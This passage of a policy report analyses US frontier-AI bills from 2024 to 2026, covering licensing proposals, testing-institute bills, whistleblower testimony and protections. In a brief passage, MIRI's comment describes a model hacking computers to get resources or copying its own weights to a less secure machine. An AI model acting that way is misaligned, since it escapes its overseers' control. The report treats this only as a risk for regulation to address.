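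Heron might also belong in the top tier. The agency would then ask, among other things, whether its alignment had been mathematically proven and whether it was inherently unable to help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected such a system to fail all these tests. The top tier would therefore amount to a ban on deployment for the foreseeable future, and Congress would have voted for that ban without knowing which models it covered.

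A weather model similar to GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, would be low-concern, and its developer would have nothing to file. GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 specialised chips. Even at full speed, these chips could have performed only about 2 × 10^22 operations in that time, a fiftieth of the lowest threshold.

The bill offers a fast-track form for larger specialised systems that would otherwise need a permit. The form is less than two pages long and has no application fee. Examples of eligible systems include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. These categories are a weak point because they are based on a system's purpose. Robins worried that a developer might train a very powerful model for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, and that the model would gain broad abilities during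 training. Mowshowitz therefore wanted the fast track to depend mainly on what a system could do.

### Chilson's criticism and the group's reply

Chilson called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" and traced it to a radical faction of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, replied in a letter to the editor that Chilson's article was deeply misleading. He disputed three points, but the bill's text supports him on only some of them.

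The first was weather forecasting. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. Green-Lowe is much closer to the truth. Most weather models would fall below the lowest threshold, and the bill names forecasting as a candidate for the fast track. A very large weather model would not be wholly exempt, because a developer using the fast track would still have to file a form, but the form is two pages long and not much of a burden.

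Green-Lowe's reply on open source was weaker. Chilson claimed that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false and pointed out that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point answers the claim about tracking users. The bill tells officials to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic decisions, but it also has officials score applicants on whether they know who their customers are, can trace misuse, can prevent dangerous modifications and can shut the system down. By Mowshowitz's count, a developer that publishes its weights would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment.

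Chilson was wrong to suggest that every open-source project would have to track its users, because the scoring applies only to high-concern systems. But he understated the problem for those systems. The bill had the same conflict between licensing and open weights as the 2023 proposals, and officials who applied its criteria seriously could almost never approve a release. Mowshowitz accepted this and thought it was correct for models that dangerous.

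The third dispute was over how long one official could shut down the industry. Chilson said the administrator could do so alone for six months. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. If Green-Lowe was right, Chilson left out an important check. But Green-Lowe did not deny that a single official could halt all frontier AI work for two months, which is still a remarkable power.

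The letter did not address several of Chilson's other complaints. He objected that fees and fines would fund the agency, which would give it a reason to impose more of them and make it less dependent on Congress. Fees are a common source of funding for regulators, and companies pay for nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget. Funding a regulator partly from its own fines is harder to defend. Chilson also pointed out that agency employees could face prosecution for wilfully refusing to do their duties under the act. The drafters presumably feared an administration that would not enforce the law, but this rule would probably make it harder for the agency to recruit.

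### Congress, the courts and the Constitution

Chilson's best evidence came from the bill's section on rulemaking. Under the Congressional Review Act, major federal rules normally wait 60 days before taking effect, to give Congress time to reject them. The bill would let the agency's head skip the wait if delay would make a major security risk worse. Chilson overstated this by calling it an exemption from the act, since the clause expressly preserves Congress's power to reject the rule afterwards.

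The next clause, on reissuing rules that Congress has rejected, is harder to excuse. An agency normally can't reissue such a rule in substantially the same form. The bill would treat a rule as new if at least one important threshold or consequence differed by 20 per cent. If Congress rejected a rule that set a threshold at 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue it at 8 × 10^24, and Congress would have to reject it again. The president could veto each rejection. Even Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, wanted this provision removed.

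The bill would also make strict rules harder to challenge than lenient ones. A court could weaken or strike down a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only if clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, showed that removing the rule posed no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Courts ordinarily strike down rules that an agency cannot rationally explain, but under the bill a badly reasoned rule might survive if it was strict and within the agency's powers. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a repost of Mowshowitz's essay, called the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet" because the agency would also have to justify loosening its rules but not tightening them. Chilson was right to make the same criticism.

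Another clause responds to the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The clause declares that Congress intends to give the agency this authority. The doctrine itself calls for a clear statement from Congress, so including one was ordinary good drafting, though Chilson saw it as an attempt to get around the courts.

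The severability clause also drew ridicule. Such clauses keep the rest of a law in force if courts strike down part of it. Under this one, judges were also supposed to amend an unconstitutional provision so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Mowshowitz came to think it was good law. But federal courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes, since that is the job of Congress, and would probably have ignored the instruction.

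Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the entire bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from speaking or publishing without official permission, and US courts rarely allow one. Duffield made the remark in a short post without a legal argument, but the bill does raise a constitutional question. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes government approval for training a model, for releasing its weights and for offering it through an online service. The constitutional objection is probably strongest for weights, because publishing them resembles publishing software code, which some federal courts have treated as speech. It is much weaker for a permit to run a data centre. Duffield's verdict on the whole bill was too sweeping, because the bill used separate permits and a court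 could have struck down one and kept the others.

The reader who complained of the ratchet also objected to the bill's novelty, counting at least 50 measures without precedent in federal law and arguing that with so many experiments at once, nobody could tell which had caused a failure. An acquaintance of Mowshowitz with experience of political campaigns read the text at his request and was more favorable, calling it a professional draft and "a very good v1". This reader's main objection was to building a new agency instead of using an existing one. The draft also has an apparent cross-reference error. The rulemaking section refers to emergency powers in Section 11, but in Mowshowitz's account Section 11 deals with appeals and the emergency powers are in Section 16.

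### The 2025 version

The group published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. By then President Trump had revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and policymakers in Washington were less willing to regulate. The new bill kept the federal permit but relied on private auditors for much of the evidence. According to the announcement, Center for AI Policy (2025), an independent auditor first certifies that a developer has adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office then reviews the audit and can demand further safeguards before it grants a permit to deploy.

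| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal body | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration | Frontier AI Administration |
| Coverage | Four tiers, with registration from 10^24 operations and permits for high-concern systems | The largest general-purpose systems, from developers that spend at least $1 billion on training |
| Narrow systems | Fast-track form | Exempt |
| Main evidence for a permit | The developer's application, which a panel scores | A certificate from an independent auditor, which the federal office reviews |
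| Hardware | Permits for clusters and a registry of chips | Security standards and customer checks for data centres |
| Liability | Duty of care, strict liability and punitive damages | Standard of care and a liability framework |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

The $1 billion exemption dealt with much of the complaint about start-ups and academic researchers, but it also made the bill far narrower. The law would have applied to perhaps a handful of developers in 2025 if the figure covers everything a company spends on training, and it might have applied to none if the figure covers a single model. Spending is also an unreliable guide to danger, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American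 models, cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but the total could still have been well below $1 billion. The 2024 test, which was based on whether a model was near the frontier, would have covered such a developer.

The use of auditors had a precedent in the 2024 bill, which would have let officials require outside audits and had private evaluators advise the panels. Making the audit compulsory would let a small federal office draw on expertise it could not hire. It would also create a new conflict of interest if developers chose and paid their own auditors, because an auditor that refused certificates might lose customers. The value of the audits would depend largely on how the federal office reviewed them. There was also no agreed standard to audit against. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent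 Verification Organizations* (2026) found that many bills still acknowledged a lack of standards for assessing AI systems and the auditors themselves.

The announcement describes permits only for deployment. Heron's developer would need an auditor's certificate before selling the model, but could train it and use it inside the company for months without one. A deployment permit would not stop the model from escaping or being stolen during those months, although the new security standards for data centres would help with theft. The 2024 version of the bill was stronger on this point.

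### No sponsor, and a few resemblances

Reason noted in 2024 that the first version lacked a congressional sponsor, and neither version appears to have found one. In its *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy conceded that its proposal was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but called it roughly the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The group published a cost estimate with the text and offered to help offices that wanted a compromise or a single piece of the bill. It also had three smaller proposals for offices that found even this too much.

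One reader of the 2024 version defended the refusal to weaken it. The reader argued that a serious bill would be ready if a disaster changed what Congress was willing to pass, and that a group that asked only for what was already possible would be like any other lobbyist. This is a reasonable case for writing such a bill, but it depends on someone in Congress remembering the text after a disaster. It also depends on the text still fitting the technology, and the 2024 thresholds were badly out of date within two years.

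Some of the same ideas returned in later bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Energy Department to run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. That avoids creating the new agency that Mowshowitz's acquaintance had objected to. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It includes annual independent audits, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. It would license independent evaluators, whereas the Center for AI Policy had wanted permits for the models. The emergency clause in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much narrower than the group's. It would let a cabinet secretary order the company involved in an incident to take proportionate action, but it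 doesn't mention a nationwide halt.

These resemblances are weak evidence that anyone borrowed from the group. Witnesses had already asked the Senate for audits and kill switches in 2023, before the first draft appeared. No clause in the later bills is documented as coming from either version. The group had also told offices that they need not credit it, which makes any borrowing hard to trace. Its central proposal, a federal permit for the AI model itself, fared worst. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI led only to a voluntary framework and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing or permitting.

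## Senate oversight proposals and the testing bills that lapsed, 2024

A week after the Center for AI Policy announced its bill, four senators published a licensing plan of their own. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent, sent it to Schumer's working group on 16 April 2024. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, they called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with the extreme risks of future AI models. They left out jobs, copyright and elections, which had taken up much of the first 2023 hearing, and presented the risks as a national security issue.

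### The Romney framework

The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) names biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those fields. The senators took the threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and said the models they had in mind did not exist yet.

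Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases and identify their customers, especially foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the overseer before training, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. The developer would need an evaluation and then a licence to release the model.

The licence would have tiers. A developer could release a low-risk model with open weights, but might be allowed to release a riskier one only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form. This handles open models better than the other licensing proposals of the time, because an open release would depend on the evaluation results. But the senators did not say how much risk would be too much for each tier.

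They also left the choice of overseer to Congress and offered four options:

- A committee of existing agencies, modelled on the one that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It could borrow experts from each agency.
- The Commerce Department, which already had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the bureau that runs export controls.
- The Energy Department, which has supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets.
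- A new agency, on the grounds that frontier models don't fit neatly into any existing one's work.

The senators asked for comments by 17 May, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a participant in Schumer's December forum, replied that day. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" and shared the senators' worry about people misusing a model, but thought the framework missed the risk of a model doing harm when its user means well. For instance, a model could hack other computers to get resources or copy its own weights to a less secure machine. That could happen during training or internal testing, before any licence application, so MIRI wanted tests for it during development too. Bengio had given the Senate much the same warning the previous July.

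MIRI also asked for outside audits and for a regulator that could change the compute threshold quickly. It cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could use roughly 6 × 10^24 operations to match an April 2024 model trained with 10^26, and would have no obligations to the overseer unless someone had lowered the threshold.

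MIRI's comment on open weights is directly relevant to the tiered licence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. An evaluator should therefore judge an open model as if it had no such training. This is a much stricter test, and a capable model could pass it only if it lacked the dangerous knowledge altogether.

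### The December bill

The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill on 19 December 2024. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) placed oversight in a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office at the Commerce Department, whose Senate-confirmed head would have a background in national security. The bill also kept part of the committee option, since eight other agencies and bureaus, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, and the bill authorised $50 million for it.

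The sponsors kept the 10^26 threshold, the checks on foreign customers and the security standards against theft, and added radiological weapons to the list of risks. Owners of very large data centres would have to report the centres' locations. The sponsors dropped the tiered licence and the duty to notify the government before training.

The bill gave the government a veto over releases in place of the licence. The office would design a test of whether a model made an attack easier than it would be without such a model. The developer would run the test, send in the results and give notice that it wanted to release the model. The head of the office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. The developer would get an explanation, and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of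 Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations carried penalties of up to $1 million a day.

A veto suits a small office better than a licence does, because the staff can concentrate on the few models that worry them. However, the bill did not make developers wait for the review, and only allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, could have sent its notice and published the weights on the same day, which would have made a prohibition three months later useless. The omission was probably an oversight, and a committee could have fixed it by adding a sentence.

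The sponsors took up little of MIRI's advice. The developer would still test its own model, although the office could review the results. Commerce could recommend a new threshold at least every two years, but Congress would have to enact it. The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". This overstates its protection against misalignment, because the office could have caught a misaligned model only if the model also scored badly on weapons or hacking. The office would, however, have had to study new risks and report on them to Congress.

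Safety groups still had good reason to support the bill. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI. It also had sponsors from both parties, which the group's own bill never had. But the Congress had 15 days left, and Romney was retiring. AIP's legislative tracker entry, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

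### Schumer's roadmap

Schumer's working group had published its own plan on 15 May 2024, a month after receiving the Romney framework. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024) collected ideas for Senate committees to turn into bills. Axios (2024) reported that Schumer preferred to move individual bills as they became ready, starting with elections, rather than one large AI package. It also reported that the group's four senators hoped to raise non-defence spending on AI to $32 billion a year as soon as possible.

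Safety groups had expected more from the Senate's AI roadmap after nine forums. The day after it was published, Jason Green-Lowe complained in the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that Senate leaders had spent a year listening without drafting any legislation and were now urging Congress to "analyze" the risks. In June the Future of Life Institute warned that leaving the details to committees might delay a law until it was too late to help. It wanted assessments before release, audits and licences for the most advanced general-purpose systems.

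Roll Call reported that technology companies widely welcomed the plan's light touch and promised funding, while civil society groups thought it did too little about the harms AI may cause, particularly to marginalised people. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, found the same split.

In Schumer's defence, any bill would have needed committee work and Republican votes, and a grand package might have been too big to pass. But the institute was right to worry about delay. DLA Piper (2024) noted that the Commerce Committee, which had most of the relevant bills, pulled some of them from a markup in May. The committee did not vote on them until 31 July, and the August recess and an election campaign followed.

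### What the testing bills would have done

The bills that reached the July markup were much milder than the Romney framework. Only one, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, put binding safety duties on companies. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced it in November 2023. Companies using "critical-impact" AI would have to carry out detailed risk assessments. They would also have to certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). Other sections covered transparency reports for "high-impact" systems and ways to label AI-generated content.

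The bill regulated uses of AI, as IBM had wanted in 2023, so a frontier model would not necessarily count as critical-impact. The Future of Life Institute asked the sponsors to include advanced general-purpose systems by name. It also wanted larger fines for larger companies, power for the Secretary of Commerce to keep an unacceptably dangerous system off the market, and no "right to cure", which lets a company escape a penalty by fixing a violation after officials find it. These changes would have made the bill a frontier safety law, but as written it had little to do with catastrophic risk. Its two sponsors stayed interested in the subject and were negotiating over a frontier bill in 2026.

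The TEST AI Act, from Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, and colleagues in both parties, would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to set up testbeds, which are controlled facilities for trying out AI systems. *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023), from Senator Blackburn's office, explained that some testbeds could be classified. This matters for weapons risks because thoroughly testing whether a model can help design a nuclear device may require secret information. The VET AI Act would have had NIST write guidelines for independent evaluators. Neither bill would have required developers to submit their models.

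Safety groups put most of their effort into a bill to authorise the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had created the institute within NIST in late 2023 without a statute, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican in Schumer's group, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills provision by provision.

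| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Special hiring authority | 30 staff, until 2035 | 15 staff, until 2029 |
| Money | No amount given | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| End date | Testbeds end after seven years | Whole section ends after six years |
| Testbeds | Yes, including tests for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats | None |
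| Power to enforce | None | None |
| Use of companies' information | Confidential | No federal or state regulator may use it against the company |

The last row shows the most serious difference. Under the House bill, if the center learned from a developer's own data that its model could help someone make a pathogen, no regulator could use that information to act against the developer. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky". The rationale for the rule was that testing was voluntary, and companies might refuse to cooperate if regulators could use the results to punish them. But the rule would have limited how states that had not yet passed a frontier law could act, in exchange for access that companies were already starting to give.

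The institute preferred other parts of the House bill, including its stronger emphasis on safety. It thought even 30 specialists were far too few, and both bills relied on companies' goodwill. The bills were valuable mainly because they would have made a group of government testers permanent, and a later law with mandatory requirements could have used that group.

### The markup and the coalition letters

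Americans for Responsible Innovation did much of the organising. In April 2024 it joined the Center for AI Safety and others in a letter asking for full funding of NIST's AI work. More than 80 organisations signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). On 29 July, two days before the markup, a second letter urged Congress to authorise the institute. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among its backers, which the Senate Commerce Committee put at more than 45 organisations.

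At the markup, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the institute bill, the Thune-Klobuchar bill, the VET AI Act and the TEST AI Act by voice vote, according to its own record. A voice vote leaves no tally, so it can make a bill look less controversial than it is. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had attacked the institute bill at length. In remarks that the newsletter Transformer published, he dismissed AI's existential dangers as "all theoretical" and accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating them. He also argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. According to MeriTalk, he complained that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" along with Biden's instructions to NIST.

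Cruz won some changes. One amendment would stop federal agencies from promoting certain ideas about AI, such as that developers should design it "in an equitable way". Another would restrict what temporary outside experts could do. He lost a vote on requiring congressional approval for technology agreements with foreign governments, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024).

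Accounts differ on how much support he had for his broader attack. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reported that the committee split 14 to 12 along party lines over an amendment to rescind Biden's order. Axios later described an amendment to replace the whole bill with a ten-year ban on that order or anything like it, and wrote that no other senator supported the amendment. These may have been two different amendments. If the report of a party-line vote is right, every Republican on the committee, including those who liked the institute, was willing to vote against Biden's order, and the bill was in more danger than its voice vote suggested.

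The House Science Committee approved its version on 11 September, also by voice vote. On 21 October, more than 60 organisations wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, asking them to agree on a final text before the end of the year. The technology trade association ITI and the safety group ARI led the effort (ITI and ARI, 2024) and assembled an unusually broad list of signatories. It included the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, as well as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. The Future of Life Institute, which had signed in July, did not sign.

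The signatories wrote mostly about American leadership. They argued that other countries were setting up safety institutes and might write the rules if the United States did not. This was sensible lobbying, but it limits what we can infer from the list of signatories. A company could sign because the institute would have no power over it and would let industry help write the standards. Meta and the Center for AI Policy both signed, but they would have been very unlikely to sign the same letter about licensing.

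### The lame-duck attempt

Donald Trump won the presidency in November after promising to repeal Biden's order, which put the institute's future in doubt. Supporters could try to pass their legislation as part of the annual defence act or a package of AI bills that Schumer and the House Speaker, Republican Mike Johnson, were discussing.

Obernolte told NOTUS, in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, that he was "highly confident" at least part of the bill would advance. Lieu said it had "a reasonable shot". Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican in Schumer's group, had just signed on to the Senate version. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, doubted that Republicans would accept anything that cost money or looked like regulation, and said that without more money the bill was "just noise". The $10 million in the House version would only have matched what Congress had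 given the institute that March.

Negotiators left the institute out of the defence act text they released on 7 December, and Axios reported the next day that the Schumer-Johnson package, the other legislative vehicle, had not materialised. Congress passed the act on 18 December. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) described its AI sections as the first, and probably the only, ones that the 2023–2024 Congress would pass. These sections mainly directed defence agencies to try out and adopt AI.

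The best-supported explanation is opposition from a few Republican senators. Axios reported that Cruz and other hold-outs had kept several AI measures, including the institute bill, out of must-pass bills. This fits what Cruz had said publicly in July. He was also about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, so by waiting a few weeks he could expect to get a bill he liked better, or no bill. This motive is inferred from his position, and he may simply have disliked the bill.

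Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, and that Senate Republicans backed out after the election. He took part in the talks, but they were private and he had an obvious interest in blaming the other party. "Senate Republicans" is also too broad, since Young and Rounds wanted the bill. Young said that nobody had offered a substantive objection to it, but Cruz's speeches seem to contradict this. Foster's theory about money was a prediction made before the bill failed, and no account of the negotiations confirms it.

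Delay probably contributed. The two chambers' bills still differed on testbeds, staff and the use of companies' information, and negotiators had only a few weeks after the election to settle these differences. The Commerce Committee did not formally send the TEST AI Act and the Thune-Klobuchar bill to the full Senate until 17 and 18 December, more than four months after approving them and too late for the defence act. By then a single senator's objection was enough to stop them. All the bills lapsed on 3 January 2025.

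Luján and his colleagues reintroduced the TEST AI Act on 7 May 2025, according to MeriTalk. Young had promised to bring back the institute bill in 2025 and offered to call it something else if that would help. Meanwhile, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI, which he could do without Congress because no statute had fixed its name or purpose. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that Young and Cantwell would reintroduce their bill on 26 February 2026, and that it would now authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards with industry.

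## Former AI company employees and the whistleblower bill, 2024 to 2026

The testing bills of 2024 relied on companies to cooperate. Employees can also provide information, but a dispute at OpenAI that year showed how a company could keep them quiet. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate open criticism. They also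 asked companies not to punish people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were still legal.

### The hearing of 17 September 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee called four former AI company insiders to testify in September 2024. All four wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, but Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) shows that they had seen very different things.

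William Saunders had the most direct evidence. He worked at OpenAI for three years, finally on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also told the senators that OpenAI often promised customers a release date and then fitted the safety work into the time left. He was in a position to see both problems, and an investigator with access to OpenAI's records could check his claims.

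Some of Saunders's other claims were second-hand. OpenAI had announced its o1 model a few days before the hearing, seven months after he left. He said it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, which he presumably knew from OpenAI's test results. He also said it had won a gold medal in a programming competition he had trained for at school. OpenAI had reported that result for a version allowed 10,000 attempts at each problem. With the 50 attempts that human contestants get, the model finished around the middle of the field. Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 per cent or more. That was his own judgement, though he said many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms.

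He asked for independent tests before and after a model's release, with the results shared, and for an oversight body like the one in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. He also wanted whistleblowers to have legal protection and a clear point of contact in government, because employees did not know which officials would understand their concerns or could act on them.

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she wrote that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she said that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it had set up with OpenAI to review such launches. Her second example was OpenAI's hurried launch of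 GPT-4o the day before a Google event. She was a director during the first launch but had left before the second. Because of her duty of confidentiality, she kept to what the press had already reported about both.

Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony about OpenAI's extensive testing and outside reviews, and asked whether it was accurate. She said that one could accurately describe the company that way, but that this left open how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer was more useful than a plain accusation, because a company can keep a promise to involve its safety team by giving the team a finished product two weeks before launch.

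She proposed six measures: transparency rules for developers, research on measuring AI and making it safe, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government and clearer liability. She did not propose licensing models, though she suggested in her written testimony that a federal authority might license auditors. She also thought Washington used competition with China as an all-purpose excuse not to regulate, since China regulated its own AI companies fairly heavily and was struggling to catch up.

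Margaret Mitchell worked on AI ethics at Google until it fired her in 2021, and later joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. She could say little about catastrophic risk and doubted that AGI was a sensible goal. In her most valuable evidence, she said that people who work on safety tend to stay too junior to influence what a company builds, because nobody gets promoted for preventing a scandal. She wanted federal money for research on how training data shapes a model's behaviour, and rules requiring companies to document their systems.

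David Evan Harris made a similar point from his time at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, where he worked on election interference and responsible AI from 2018 to 2023. Both his teams had since disappeared. He asked for licensing, liability and hard-to-remove markers in AI-generated content. He had also helped draft state bills in California, and he described seeing lobbyists there persuade legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which makes a requirement optional. The changes he saw were to bills on deepfakes and elections, and he did not claim inside knowledge of how companies handled dangerous models.

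When Blumenthal turned to whistleblowers, Saunders said that OpenAI's exit agreement had also barred people from revealing that they had signed it. Mitchell described a potential whistleblower as one person alone against a rich company's lawyers, and wished there were an agency that such a person could call with a hypothetical question. Toner said that because Congress had passed so few rules for AI, a company could do something alarming without breaking any law. An employee would then have to guess whether, for example, the matter was financial enough for the securities regulator's protections to apply. Blumenthal agreed that a strict reading of existing law might leave such employees unprotected.

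### Grassley's bill

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. He had written to Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's agreements. The bill's co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz.

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any employer and almost any AI system, but excludes common products, such as word processors, that merely contain AI. Employees of a bank could therefore use it, as could employees of OpenAI.

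The bill covers three kinds of information:

- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain state-of-the-art AI
- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The third category matters most because it covers conduct that breaks no law. The employee must reasonably believe that the information fits one of the categories, but does not have to be right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The phrase still excludes a good deal. Saunders's worry that OpenAI would not be ready for AGI in time would probably be too general for the third category, although his account of how easily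 an engineer could have stolen GPT-4 would fit the first almost perfectly.

The bill protects employees who report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts a warning online, so it gives the signatories of the 2024 letter only part of what they wanted. It also does not create the contact point that Saunders and Mitchell asked for. CAISI has the government's best-known experts on frontier models but no regulatory powers, so a report to it may not be protected, and a cautious employee would do better to write to a member of Congress.

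An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from an aviation safety law of 2000. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This burden matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation and can usually find another reason for firing someone. If the department has not decided within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

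The bill allows up to six years to sue, or ten in some cases, but the aviation law gives people only 90 days to file the initial complaint. Someone who misses the 90-day deadline would probably be unable to sue under the bill. The sponsors could easily fix this in committee.

Under Grassley's bill, an employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Employers could not make staff waive these rights or force them into private arbitration before they sought relief. Arbitration is an obstacle for people who leave technology companies. In March 2025 Meta used the severance agreement of a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to get an arbitrator's order against promoting her memoir, which criticized the company. The next month she told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley that Meta had briefed Chinese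 officials on AI, which Meta denied. She had left in 2017 and so knew little first-hand about recent models. The bill would not have protected the memoir, because it does not cover disclosures made by publishing a book, but it would have protected testimony to Congress about the kinds of danger or violation it covers.

### An engineer reports a legal danger

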